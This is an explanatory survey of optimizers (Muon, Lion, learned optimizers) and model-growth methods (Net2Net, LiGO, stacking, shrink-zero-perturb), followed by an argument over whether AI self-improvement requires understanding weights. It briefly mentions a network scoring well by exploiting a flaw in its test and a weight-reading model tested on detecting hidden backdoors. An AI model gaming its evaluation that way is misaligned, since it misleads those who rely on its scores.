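Developers of large language models have started to replace AdamW with Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's models, states that Muon trains most of their parts because it converges faster and makes training more stable. AdamW still trains the embeddings, the layer that predicts the next token, the normalisation weights and a few other small parts. DeepSeek also rescaled Muon's updates to reuse its AdamW settings. The GPT-2 test used the same method to compare Celo2 and Muon fairly.

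*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* cites an estimate by Liu and colleagues (2025) that Muon needs about half as much computation as AdamW to train models with several billion weights. It lists the Kimi K2 models among those trained with Muon. The GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 models also use Muon, according to Roitman (2026) in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

Halving the computation is a much larger gain than any learned optimizer has shown over AdamW at these sizes. A developer who already uses Muon would also have little reason to switch to a learned optimizer that only matches it and needs more memory. A failed run at this scale wastes a great deal of computation, so stability matters as much as the final loss. The evidence that learned optimizers are stable comes from models with at most 1.3 billion weights.

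### Lion, an optimizer found by program search

A computer can also discover an optimizer as a short program instead of a neural network. Chen and colleagues (2023) found Lion by an automatic search that started from the code of AdamW, changed it many times and kept the versions that trained small test models best. They then simplified the winner. With gradient g, momentum m and learning rate η, the result is:

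d = sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

w ← w − η(d + λw)

Lion's sign function keeps only whether a number is positive or negative, so every weight moves by exactly η at every step, apart from the weight decay λw. AdamW does this only on its first step. Lion also stores one running average where AdamW stores two, which halves the optimizer's memory.

In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, Lion had the fastest update of all 24 optimizers at a billion weights, but its perplexity was worse than AdamW's at every size. It was also the least sensitive to the learning rate. Multiplying or dividing the rate by five raised its perplexity by at most 0.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the sign function, which limits how far any weight can move in one step, but they add that low sensitivity is not impressive when perplexity is mediocre at every rate.

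## Starting a larger model from a smaller trained one

Unlike a learned optimizer, which changes a network's weights but not its size, a growth operator enlarges a trained network by adding width (more neurons in each layer), depth (more layers) or both. It starts with weights that already work, whereas a graph hypernetwork starts with only the architecture.

### Adding neurons

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, gave the basic rule for width. It copies a hidden neuron with all its incoming weights, then divides the outgoing weight among the copies. The three-neuron network from the discussion of symmetries shows why the output stays the same. For the input (1, 1) that network outputs 5, and neuron A, which has an outgoing weight of 2, contributes 6 of it. After the operator adds a copy, A′, the network looks like this:

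| Hidden neuron | Weights from the two inputs | Bias | Weight to the output | Contribution for input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A′ | 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3, −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The contributions still add up to 5. If both copies had kept the outgoing weight of 2, the output would be 11. A and A′ also produce equal values for every other input, so the function stays the same.

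The copies also stay identical to each other during training, as the copied neurons of a graph hypernetwork can. Suppose the correct output is 6 and the loss is the squared error. For each copy, the gradient is −6 for the outgoing weight and −2 for each incoming weight and the bias. With a learning rate of 0.01, both copies end up with incoming weights 1.02 and 2.02, bias 0.02 and outgoing weight 1.06. Because they are still identical, the network with four hidden neurons can still compute only what three could.

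A little noise in the weights separates the copies. If the first incoming weight of A′ is 1.1 instead of 1, A′ produces 3.1 and the network outputs 5.1. The gradient entries for the outgoing weights are now −5.4 and −5.58. After one step the outgoing weights differ, so the incoming weights also start to receive different gradients. With the noise, the larger network only approximately matches the smaller one at the start. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, separates the copies without added noise.

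### Adding layers

To add depth, Net2Net inserts a layer whose weight table is the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, and ReLU leaves such numbers unchanged, so the values (3, 1, 2) pass through the new layer unchanged. This layer needs no noise because each of its neurons has different incoming weights. This method fails with a sigmoid, which would turn 0.5 into 0.62, and with tanh, which would turn it into 0.46. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) lists both as exceptions.

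In a network with skip connections, such as a transformer, a new residual block can be added without changing the network's output, whatever the activation function. The block computes x + Bσ(Ax), so if B starts as all zeros, the block outputs exactly x. It can still train, because the gradient for B is e σ(Ax)ᵀ, where e is the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output, and this does not depend on B. The gradient for A does contain B, so A only starts to change at the second step.

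Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of growth on Inception, an image classifier, using ImageNet. They trained a narrow version with about 30% of the usual weights in most layers, then widened it to the standard size. The widened network learned faster than one started from random weights or one widened with random neurons, but it reached the same final accuracy as the network started from random weights. Chen and colleagues concluded that a network's size determines the accuracy it can reach, and that growth only shortens the time needed to reach it. They intended the method for researchers who test one design after another, with each training run taking a week or a month.

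### Copying rules for transformers

The early growth operators for transformers were also rules written by people. Gong and colleagues (2019) doubled the depth of the language model BERT by putting a second copy of all its trained layers on top of the first, a method called stacking. They had observed that upper layers do much the same work as lower ones. bert2BERT (2021) adapted Net2Net's width rule to transformers and used stacking for depth. Progressive methods grow a model several times within one run, so that early steps take less computation. One of them is staged training (Shen and colleagues, 2022), which requires the optimizer's state and learning-rate schedule as well as the weights, according to Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*

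Stacking a copy of the trained layers on top of the originals changes the function the network computes, because the upper copy receives inputs it wasn't trained on. The copied layers don't need added noise to become different from the originals, because layers at different depths receive different inputs and gradients.

Recent progressive methods refine the choice of layers to copy. *UpLoop* (2026) grows a model in two stages. To build a 32-layer model, it would train 8 layers, stack them to make 16, then keep the first 4 and last 4 and use the middle 8 three times (4 + 24 + 4 = 32). *From Growing to Looping* (2026) adds four layers at a time by copying layers from the middle of the model. Both methods also copy the running averages that Adam keeps for each weight. Without them, Adam's first step would move every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient, which could damage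 layers that already work.

### LiGO

Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*, fitted the growth rule to data instead of writing it by hand. Their linear growth operator, LiGO, treats the small model's weights as one long list Θ and multiplies it by a table M to get the large model's weights:

Θ′ = MΘ

Every new weight is therefore a weighted sum of old ones. The difficulty is the size of M. BERT-Small has 6 layers of width 512, and BERT-Base has 12 layers of width 768. Even with only one square weight table per layer, M would need about 7.1 million rows and 1.6 million columns, or 11 trillion numbers. LiGO makes it manageable by splitting the work into two steps:

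1. For width, it multiplies each old table W_j by two learned tables, B_j and A_j, each 768 by 512 in this example. The product B_j W_j A_jᵀ is 768 by 768. Each of its rows mixes old rows, and each of its columns mixes old columns.
2. For depth, it makes each new layer l a weighted sum of the widened old layers:

   W′_l = Σ_j w_lj B_j W_j A_jᵀ

   The mixing proportions w fill a table of 12 by 6, just 72 numbers.

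In the simplified example, these tables hold 4.7 million numbers instead of 11 trillion. A real transformer has several weight tables per layer, but Wang and colleagues use the same width table for many of them. Sharing the table also keeps the skip connections aligned, since the layers they join must expand in the same way.

The hand-written rules are special cases of LiGO. Stacking two layers to make four gives w the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Repeating each layer immediately after itself gives (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). LiGO can also use values between 0 and 1, such as (0.8, 0.3).

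Fitting M takes 100 steps of gradient descent through the large model, as in training a hypernetwork. These steps change only A, B and w. Training then continues on the large model's own weights, without M. Fitting for longer does not help much. With 10,000 fitting steps, BERT-Base reached the target loss after 214,000 further steps instead of 215,000, but the longer fit used more computation than it saved.

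LiGO is a learned method in a weaker sense than a learned optimizer, because M must be fitted from scratch for each pair of models.

The table shows how much computation each method saved in reaching the same quality as a model trained from scratch. DeiT-B is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

| Method | BERT-Base, grown from BERT-Small | DeiT-B, grown from DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge inheritance (the small model acts as a teacher) | −5.7% | −11.2% |
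| bert2BERT | 29.0% | 40.8% |
| Stacking | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Stacking in several stages (MSLT) | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| LiGO | 44.7% | 55.4% |

Knowledge inheritance needed more computation than training from scratch, because the small model runs throughout training. For GPT2-Medium, grown from GPT2-Base, LiGO saved 22.5% of the computation. GPT2-Medium has 345 million weights, about three times GPT2-Base's 117 million, although Wang and colleagues describe the small models as half as big.

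### What the savings count

These percentages measure how much sooner the grown model reaches the same loss. BERT-Base trained from scratch for 400,000 steps, and the grown version reached the target loss after about 215,000. The loss falls slowly near the end of a run, so a small lead in loss can save many steps.

The grown models perform about as well as those trained from scratch. On GLUE, a set of language tests, the grown BERT-Base averaged 82.57 and the one trained from scratch 82.25. On SQuAD, they scored 78.76 and 78.79. The grown DeiT-B was slightly more accurate on ImageNet, at 81.71% against 81.10%.

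The savings include the 100 steps for fitting M but apparently leave out the small model's training. Cutting the steps from 400,000 to 215,000 saves 46%, which already accounts for the whole reported saving of 44.7%. BERT-Small had trained for 220,000 steps, and judging by depth and width, each took about 22% as much computation as a BERT-Base step. If the batches were the same size, its training took about 12% as much computation as the 400,000-step BERT-Base run, and counting it would reduce the saving to about 32%.

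Wang and colleagues also grew BERT-Base from a BERT-Small trained for only 50,000 steps, which saved 35.2% of the computation. Subtracting the computation used to train BERT-Small again leaves about 32%, so the extra 170,000 steps on the small model saved about as much computation as they used. For GPT-2, training the small model could take more computation than it saves. A GPT2-Base step takes over a quarter of the computation of a GPT2-Medium step, so if both models trained for the same number of steps, training GPT2-Base would use more than the 22.5% saved.

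If a small model is trained only to be grown into a larger one, its training compute has to be counted in the larger model's total. It can be left out if the developer needs the small model anyway, as when releasing a family of models, or if the small model is a public checkpoint that someone else trained.

### When training from scratch wins

Mallik and colleagues examined how long the advantage of growth lasts, using GPT-2-style language models of 14 million to 1.2 billion weights that they grew only in width. They question Net2Net's principle that the larger network should start by computing the same function as the smaller one. Their method, shrink-zero-perturb (SZP), multiplies the small model's weights by 0.4, fills the new positions with zeros, and adds noise to every weight. The grown model no longer computes the small model's function, but it recovered the small model's loss within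 a few steps and then learned faster than a model grown with Net2Net.

They attribute the difference to symmetry. Net2Net's copied neurons start out almost alike and are slow to take on separate roles, so the larger model makes less use of its new capacity. In the language models, Net2Net helped early on, but training from scratch had overtaken it by the end of the run, so measuring the saving partway through would overstate Net2Net's benefit.

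SZP did better. After training on the usual 20 tokens per weight, the grown models had a lower loss than models trained from scratch, up to the largest size. At 1.2 billion weights, the grown model scored 0.4 to 4.4 points higher on six multiple-choice tests. Some of those scores are close to chance and come from a single checkpoint, so Mallik and colleagues treat them only as a sanity check.

The growth factor, the large model's number of weights divided by the small one's, also matters. The table gives the largest growth factor at which SZP still beat training from scratch, for a model of 287 million weights, at different points in a run of 20 tokens per weight.

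| Computation used (10^18 operations) | Largest useful growth factor, small model free | Largest useful growth factor, small model counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| 4.01 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 7.54 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 8.72 | 5.0 | none |
| 9.90 | 4.6 | none |

By the end of the run, growing a small model into a larger one gave no advantage, whatever the increase in size, when the small model's training was included in the total. The exact factors are uncertain because they come from curves fitted to a few runs. Mallik and colleagues recommend doubling a model's size as the safest choice, and growing models mainly when the training budget is 20 tokens per weight or less.

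A small model can also train for too long to be a good starting point. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments in which a model trained on D₁ tokens, then continued for D₂ more, either after growing or on a new kind of text. One formula fitted the final loss well:

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

The constants A, α₁, α₂, α₃ and E are estimated from the data. More training of the small model lowers the first factor, so the larger model starts from a lower loss. But it also brings the exponent of D₂ closer to zero, so each further token reduces the loss by less.

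Liew and Kato stacked a model of 0.5 billion weights into one of a billion. The grown model did better than one trained from scratch when both were trained on few tokens, and worse when both were trained on many. This comparison favored the grown model, because it left out the tokens used to train the small one. They also found larger gradients when training continued from heavily trained models, and suggest that such weights are harder to improve further. The formula implies that a heavily trained start will eventually do worse than a lightly trained one, but they could not confirm this because random variation hid the difference in their longest runs.

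The case for growing public checkpoints into larger models is weaker now that developers train even small language models on trillions of tokens. That much training makes the small models useful on their own but poor starting points for a long training run at a larger size.

### Growth in large language models

Researchers disagree about how often developers use growth. Mallik and colleagues write that it is largely absent from production training. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, calls it an open secret that many laboratories practise without publishing their recipes. One of his examples, GPT-4, is weak evidence because OpenAI reported predicting the model's performance from smaller runs, which does not require reusing their weights.

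His other examples are clearer. The developers of SOLAR (2023) duplicated and restacked the layers of a 7-billion-weight model to make one with 10.7 billion weights, a growth factor of about 1.5, which is well inside the range that Mallik and colleagues found useful. Other developers have turned ordinary models into mixtures of experts. In such a model, each layer has many alternative fully connected blocks, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Most of the added weights are unused for any given token, so the model grows much faster than the computation per token. Sparse upcycling (2022) starts from the weights of a trained ordinary model and, according to Shravan, recovers most of the computation spent on it.

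Qwen1.5-MoE (2024) began as a model with 1.8 billion weights, and its developers divided the fully connected blocks into experts. Shravan reports that the resulting model matched an ordinary model with 7 billion weights and took about a quarter of the computation to train. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting from a smaller model, since a mixture of experts needs less computation than an ordinary model of similar quality even when trained from scratch.

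Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes growth at a much larger scale. The finished model is a mixture of experts with 560 billion weights, about 27 billion of them active for each token. Meituan first trained a 14-layer version on tens of billions of tokens, stacked two copies of it to make 28 layers, and continued training for about 20 trillion tokens. Training the small model used at most about half a percent of the text. Meituan grew the model early because its experiments suggested that training the small model for too long makes the larger one learn less from each token, in line with Liew and Kato's results.

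The evidence that stacking helped comes from a test on a smaller model with 6 billion active weights. Its loss rose just after stacking, then fell faster than that of a model with random starting weights, and ended lower. Meituan did not publish a comparison at 560 billion weights, which would have required a second full run. LongCat-Flash scored about as well as other leading open models of its time, so growing it early did no obvious harm. How much stacking had helped by the end of its 20 trillion tokens of training is unknown.

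Shravan grew his own model in stages from 1.78 billion weights into a mixture of experts with about 119 billion, on a single machine with eight GPUs. In the last stage, he compressed the experts' weights and trained adapters on top of them, with 2.26 billion weights in total. The report gives losses but no benchmark scores or comparison with training from scratch, so it doesn't show how good the final model is. It also documents growth steps that broke something later training depended on, even though the enlarged model had a plausible loss.

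## Whether changing weights requires understanding them

Net2Net's designers can prove that their rule leaves a network's function unchanged. Nobody has a comparable proof for shrink-zero-perturb, which changes the function, yet it gave better language models. An older argument about artificial intelligence implies that success without understanding cannot go far. Applied to weights, it has three steps:

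1. Improving a system requires understanding it.
2. Neither people nor AI systems understand the weights of a trained network.
3. An AI system therefore cannot improve itself by working on its weights.

Few researchers would dispute the second step for large networks today. Researchers disagree mostly about the first step, and about what "understanding" means in it.

### An argument about brains

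The best-known version of this argument is a 2011 essay by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that machines would far surpass human intelligence by about 2045, an event he called the singularity. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They thought the understanding would not arrive in time.

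Their reason was the complexity brake, the idea that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and the more complicated theories they need to describe it (quoted by the economist Arnold Kling in *The Complexity Brake*). The brain is an extreme case, because evolution has shaped each of its circuits separately. The complexity brake is a claim about how science progresses. It applies to building or improving things only with a further premise, which *Existential risk from AI*, a web page that maps the argument, also quotes: without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity".

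The further premise now looks weaker. Developers have since built, from scratch, systems that write, translate and program, without a deep theory of cognition. Allen and Greaves could still reply that going much further will need one. Kling's version of the brake allows for this, since he extends it to cancer and macroeconomics, where he thinks people make a lot of progress before it takes hold. If that is right, methods that work on weights without understanding would succeed at first and then stall, and no result on a small network could refute the brake.

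Kurzweil argues, both in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), his reply to Allen, and in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, his reply to another critic, that the design of the brain is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself, because the genome contains the design and the genome is small. Similarly, if the program that trains a language model takes up a megabyte, and the model's trillion weights take up two bytes each, the weight file is two million times as long as the program. People can therefore improve the program without being able to read the weights. But the comparison leaves out the training data, which supplies most of what the weights contain, as experience does for a brain.

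Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts two things as recursive self-improvement: an AI improving its own files, and an AI building an entirely new system. Even if all three steps of the argument hold, they rule out only the first.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that the singularity "does not require understanding", because scanning lets people model and simulate systems that they do not understand. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts Allen and Greaves's answer that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

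This objection does not apply to a weight file. The file is a complete diagram, but anyone can also run it, copy it exactly, change one number and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain. Trial and error therefore works much better on networks than the comparison with neuroscience suggests.

### Can a system see itself from outside?

New Savanna's *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026) applies the argument directly to weights. The blogger asks whether believers in self-improving AI imagine a system that can view its own code from outside, as a programmer does. He put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, which wrote the passage about weights. According to that passage, a programmer who looks at code finds names, logic and intentions, while a language model given its own weights would find hundreds of billions of numbers with no readable structure.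 The passage also claims that this is a limit in principle, on the grounds that a system cannot analyse itself, as Gödel's incompleteness theorem supposedly proves for arithmetic.

The point about readability is fair, and the work on reading weights so far mostly supports it. The appeal to Gödel does not work. His theorem shows that any consistent formal system of a certain strength leaves some true statements unproved, but improving a network requires only a change that helps and a way to check that it helped, not every truth about the network. The system doing the analysis can also be separate from the one being analyzed. One copy of a model can study another copy, much as a LoRAcle built on Qwen3-14B reads adapters for Qwen3-14B. The blogger also allows for improvement by an evolutionary process, which needs no outside view.

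Two research programmes on self-improvement also differ in whether they rely on proof or testing. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Schmidhuber proposed a machine more than 20 years ago that would prove mathematically which changes to its own code would make it more intelligent before making them. In effect, he accepted the first step of the argument and tried to satisfy it. Such proofs are extremely difficult in practice. The computer scientist Jeff Clune works on algorithms that form a hypothesis, run an experiment and use the result to choose the next one, as scientists do. Both approaches change program code rather than weights.

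Whether AI systems could come to understand weights is a separate question, and iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* is cautiously hopeful about it. It proposes a language model that answers questions about another model's weights. The great advantage of this approach is that it wouldn't be limited to the inputs somebody tried, as methods that study a model while it runs are. One large obstacle is the number of weights. Llama-3.1-8B can take in 131,072 tokens at a time, so even with 4,096 weights packed into each token, only 6.7% of its own weights would fit.

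According to the notes, training data is the weakest part of the plan. Teaching a system to explain weights seems to require many networks that have already been explained, and nobody has such a collection for ordinary trained networks. One workaround is to make networks whose workings are known in advance, by training them to follow generated flow charts or by compiling readable programs directly into weights. A system that learned from these might not be able to explain networks whose workings nobody designed.

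### Three tests of comprehension

The argument is hard to assess while "understanding" stays vague. A system comprehends a change to a network's weights, in the sense that matters for improving the network, to the extent that it can:

- predict what the change will do before anyone makes it,
- explain why the change works, well enough for someone else to apply the explanation to a new case,
- design a change that reaches a stated goal, with no loss measured on that network to correct it.

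The two-weight network from the first training example shows how these abilities differ from ordinary training. It outputs w₂ · w₁ · x, so with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and x = 1, it gives 2, but the correct output is 3. Anyone who knows the formula can design a one-step fix by setting w₁ to 1.5, predict that the output will then be exactly 3, and explain that the output is a product.

The ability to predict what a weight change will do comes in degrees, and ordinary training by gradient descent has a little of it. The gradient predicts how the loss will change, but it is reliable only for very small moves. In the example, the gradient entries were −4 and −2 and the weights moved by 0.2 and 0.1, so the loss should have fallen by 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, from 1 to zero. It actually fell to 0.23. Training therefore has to measure the gradient again after each step.

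In a real network, one can always predict the effect of a change by applying it to a copy and running the copy. This method is crude, but it gives the right answer for every input tested. A meaningful prediction test therefore has to rule out running the changed network, or at least require that the prediction take much less computation than running it.

### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the opposing view "competence without comprehension" and set it out at length in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. He argued that Darwin and Alan Turing had each overturned the traditional view that skilled work comes from a mind that understands what it is doing. Natural selection produces excellent designs without a designer, and a computer does arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Termites also build elaborate mounds without any termite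 having a plan of the mound.

Dennett held that a design can have reasons that nobody has ever represented, which he called free-floating rationales. A trained weight fits this description well, since it has its value because that value lowered the loss, whether or not anyone can explain how. He also held that comprehension is made of competences and comes in degrees, so it is a mistake to look for a single point at which it begins.

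The third part ranks creatures by how they find good behaviour. Darwinian creatures are born with their behaviour, and selection removes the failures. Skinnerian creatures try things and repeat what gets rewarded. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first try out actions in an inner model, so a bad idea can fail without harming them. Evolution strategies, which perturb a learned optimizer's weights and move towards whatever scored better, belong near the bottom of this ranking. A Popperian method would use a model of the effects of proposed weight changes to screen them before making any. Networks that read weights to predict accuracy could in principle do the screening, but Unterthiner and colleagues tested theirs on networks produced by ordinary training, not on deliberate edits.

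Dennett's slogan does not settle the argument about self-improvement, because he also thought that a designer who understands the work can make large changes that blind search would take far too long to reach. Someone can accept his account of termites and still think that the most valuable improvements to AI need such a designer.

### Where each method's success comes from

The first step of the argument is better put as the claim that one has to understand a network to make it better than ordinary training would with the same data and computation. If the step covered every kind of improvement, gradient descent would refute it, but nobody who makes the argument denies that training works. The methods covered so far are relevant to the narrower claim only if their success does not simply come from a loss, from weights that a loss has already produced, or from knowledge that people built in.

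| Method | What it learned from | What people built in | Feedback from a new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of weights | Measured facts about the networks in a zoo | Symmetries, standard forms, summary statistics | None |
| Hypernetworks for adapters | The frozen model's loss on many texts | The adapter's rank and position | None |
| Graph hypernetworks | The loss of many architectures on labelled images | Rules for copying and rescaling weights | None at first, then ordinary training |
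| Generators of weights | Stored checkpoints | Alignment and compression | None |
| Learned optimizers | The results of many short training runs | Running averages and, in Celo2, orthogonalization and a schedule | A gradient at every step |
| Growth operators | The small model's weights, plus 100 fitting steps in LiGO | Formulas for adding neurons and layers | Ordinary training |

Every method in the table that changes weights gets its ability to do so from optimizing a loss. This alone does not show that the methods lack understanding, because people also learn from feedback. The last column is more informative because it shows whether a method can work on a new network without feedback.

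Hypernetworks that write adapters come closest to designing a change unaided. CLIK and Doc-to-LoRA each write an adapter in one pass, without using a loss on the new document to correct it. Navon and colleagues' reader similarly adapted intact classifiers to corrupted pictures with a single correction. These networks design changes without feedback, but only for jobs very similar to the ones in training. CLIK's adapters got the model to follow a passage that contradicted a well-known fact only 56% of the time. Graph hypernetworks also design without feedback when they fill in the weights of a new architecture, but with GHN-3's weights, 65 of the 74 networks in PyTorch performed close to chance.

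LoRAcles have the best claim to passing the prediction test, since they describe what an adapter will do without running it, although they often get the details wrong. No method in the table passes the explanation test. The existing explanations of why a weight change works came from people who studied the method afterwards.

Net2Net's designers pass all three tests for widening a network. They can say in advance that the output will not change, prove why, and widen the network without measuring a loss. To do this they need to understand the algebra of layers, but not what any single neuron does. That is enough to change a network safely, but shrink-zero-perturb gave up the guarantee of unchanged output and improved networks more.

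Learned optimizers are the strongest evidence against the stricter claim, because they sometimes go beyond ordinary training. ELO, for example, beat AdamW on ImageNet. People designed its meta-training, but no one chose the optimizer's few hundred weights, and a search that only compared losses found most of them. The gains are small, however, and the orthogonalization in Celo2, another learned optimizer, comes from Muon. People devised Muon for a reason they could state, that a few strong directions dominate the updates, though why correcting this helps so much is still being researched. So far, people with a partial explanation have produced the larger improvement, and the search has added a little to it.

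Program search is a clearer example because people can read the programs it produces. The search that found the Lion optimizer needed no theory of why taking the sign of the momentum would work, and people simplified and interpreted the rule only after the search had selected it.

### What researchers found inside learned optimizers

If a learned optimizer works, its weights must contain something useful about how to train networks. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2021), Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried to find out what. They meta-trained recurrent networks as optimizers on small problems, such as linear regression and a toy classification task, where the networks did better than well-tuned standard rules. They then analyzed how the trained networks worked.

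A recurrent optimizer keeps a list of numbers h, its state, for every weight it trains. At each step it combines h with the new gradient g to get the next state, and reads the update off that state. Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are states that stay put when the gradient is zero. Close to a fixed point h*, the complicated network behaves almost like a simple linear rule:

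h_new − h* ≈ J(h − h*) + bg

Here J is a table of numbers and b a list of numbers, both from the trained network. Along each natural direction (eigenvector) of J, the state shrinks by a constant factor λ per step and then gains a term proportional to the new gradient. This is the formula for momentum, with λ in place of β₁. The optimizers had therefore learned momentum in training, and the analysis gives its decay rate. With λ = 0.9, a gradient still has 35% of its original influence ten steps later.

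They found other familiar techniques by the same kind of analysis:

- Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of unusually large gradients. The curve relating gradient to update flattens at both ends. If it has the shape of tanh, for example, a gradient of 0.1 produces an update of about 0.1, but a gradient of 10 produces an update of 1.
- A learning-rate schedule. The state drifts even when every gradient is zero, so it can act as a clock, and the curve becomes less steep as the clock runs.
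- Learning-rate adaptation, in which a run of large gradients moves the state to a region where the curve is less steep. This resembles AdamW's division by √v, but the mechanism is new.

These results count against the first step of the argument. People invented momentum, clipping and schedules over decades, guided by theory and experience. A search that compared the results of training runs arrived at the same techniques, and the improvement came before anyone knew they were there.

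The work of Maheswaranathan and colleagues also counts against the idea that learned weights are unreadable in principle. They explained the main behaviour of networks that nobody had designed by hand, in terms precise enough to calculate with. But these were small networks with a single narrow job, and the researchers already knew from decades of work on optimization which mechanisms to look for. A language model does a vast number of tasks, and nobody has a list of its techniques to check against.

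The optimizers had also learned about gradients, not about what the target's weights mean. They would apply the same rule to a weight that helps recognise a cat and to one that helps translate French. A self-improving system could therefore get better at training without understanding any better what training produces.

### Alien understanding or interpolation

Someone who accepts the first step can still defend the methods by denying the second, arguing that networks that read weights do understand them, in a way that people cannot follow. Unterthiner and colleagues' accuracy predictors are a plausible example. They predicted accuracy nearly perfectly on networks like those in training, and a search for simple rules behind the predictions found no clear signal. If understanding means successful prediction, the predictors have some of it, and it would be prejudice to demand that they also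 put it into words.

The opposite reply is that these systems only interpolate between their training examples. This is mostly right for weight generators. Several early ones did little more than reproduce their training checkpoints. The generator trained on 300 language models beat the nearest stored model for blends of text types, but not for single types, which lay at the edge of its collection. Even the accuracy predictors may have learned little, since part of their success came from telling failed training runs from successful ones.

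Learned optimizers are less of an exception than they seem. Celo2 trained a network about a million times as large as those in its meta-training, which is far from interpolation in terms of size. But its inputs are gradients and running averages for one weight, and these look much the same in small and large networks, especially because its designers randomly rescaled the targets and normalised its output. A good part of its generalization therefore came from what people already knew about scale.

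A system that interpolates doesn't necessarily lack understanding, because human experts also do best on cases that resemble ones they know. The two replies differ in practice only when a system meets a new kind of case, where a reader that had learned how weights produce behaviour should do better than one that had learned which weights go with which labels. Kabra and colleagues' weight oracle is one of the few systems whose tests bear on this. If learning to calculate a tiny transformer's outputs had been a step towards understanding such networks, it should have helped their language model detect hidden backdoors, but the model's score on a wide range of attacks went down.

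In most of these experiments a person also decided what counted as better, a point often left out of arguments about understanding. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, lists the evaluator, the signal that defines "better", among the things a system might improve, alongside its outputs, its trained behaviour and the research process itself. Blind search over weights can achieve a lot with a good signal, but it cannot detect when the signal is wrong, as when a network scores well by exploiting a flaw in its test. Detecting this requires some understanding of what the score was for, which is different from understanding what the weights do and cannot come from the loss.

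## How far these methods are from improving a frontier-scale network

A way of improving networks without understanding them would be most valuable for the largest models, which take the most computation to train. Mistral (2026) lists Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion weights, which the company published in late October, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon's Ergo followed on 1 December with 1.1 trillion, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Both are mixtures of experts, with only about 5% of their weights active for any one token. Improving such a network means getting a better model than the best ordinary training would produce with the same computation, or an equally good one with less computation.

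### Size

The table sets the largest network that each method has handled against Mistral Large 4.

| Method | Largest network so far | Weights | Mistral Large 4 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading all the weights of a network | Vision transformer | 86 million | 12,000 |
| Generating all the weights | GPT-2-style language model | 355 million | 3,000 |
| Predicting starting weights, without copied blocks | GPT-2-Large | 774 million | 1,400 |
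| Learned optimizer | GPT-3-style language model | 1.3 billion | 800 |
| Writing an adapter | HY-WU's image-editing model | 80 billion | 13 |
| Enlarging by a fixed rule | LongCat-Flash | 560 billion | 2 |

Neither of the last two rows involves much learning about weights at frontier scale, though both look close to it. *Position* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes HY-WU, Tencent's image-editing system. Its hypernetwork has 8.11 billion weights and writes 0.72 billion numbers, less than 1% of the 80-billion-weight model they modify. Ordinary training had already produced that model, which stays frozen. LongCat-Flash grew by a simple rule, stacking two copies of its layers. LiGO, the growth operator that learns its rule from data, has not gone beyond 345 million weights.

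Memory is a smaller problem for learned optimizers than these factors suggest. Celo2 keeps about five numbers per weight. At 4 bytes per number, that comes to 22 terabytes for a model of Ergo's size, compared with 13 for Adam. About 275 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold the 22 terabytes, and a frontier training run uses many thousands of GPUs.

### Computation

Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token: a multiplication and an addition on the forward pass, and about twice as much on the backward pass. The largest test of a learned optimizer, on 1.3 billion weights and about 10 billion tokens, therefore took

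6 × 1.3·10⁹ × 10¹⁰ ≈ 8·10¹⁹ operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 5·10²⁶ floating-point operations. That is about six million times as much, and the largest runs since then have probably used more.

The gap in computation is much wider than the gap in size because frontier models also train on far more text. LongCat-Flash, which has 27 billion active weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, 2,000 times as many as the 1.3-billion-weight test. By the same formula, this took about 3·10²⁴ operations. The longer training matters because learned optimizers tend to fail late. On ImageNet, μLO diverged only after 65,000 steps, so stability in a short run is weak evidence of stability in a run many times longer.

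Celo2 had a tiny fraction of VeLO's meta-training but stayed stable on larger models, so more meta-training alone doesn't make these methods work at frontier scale.

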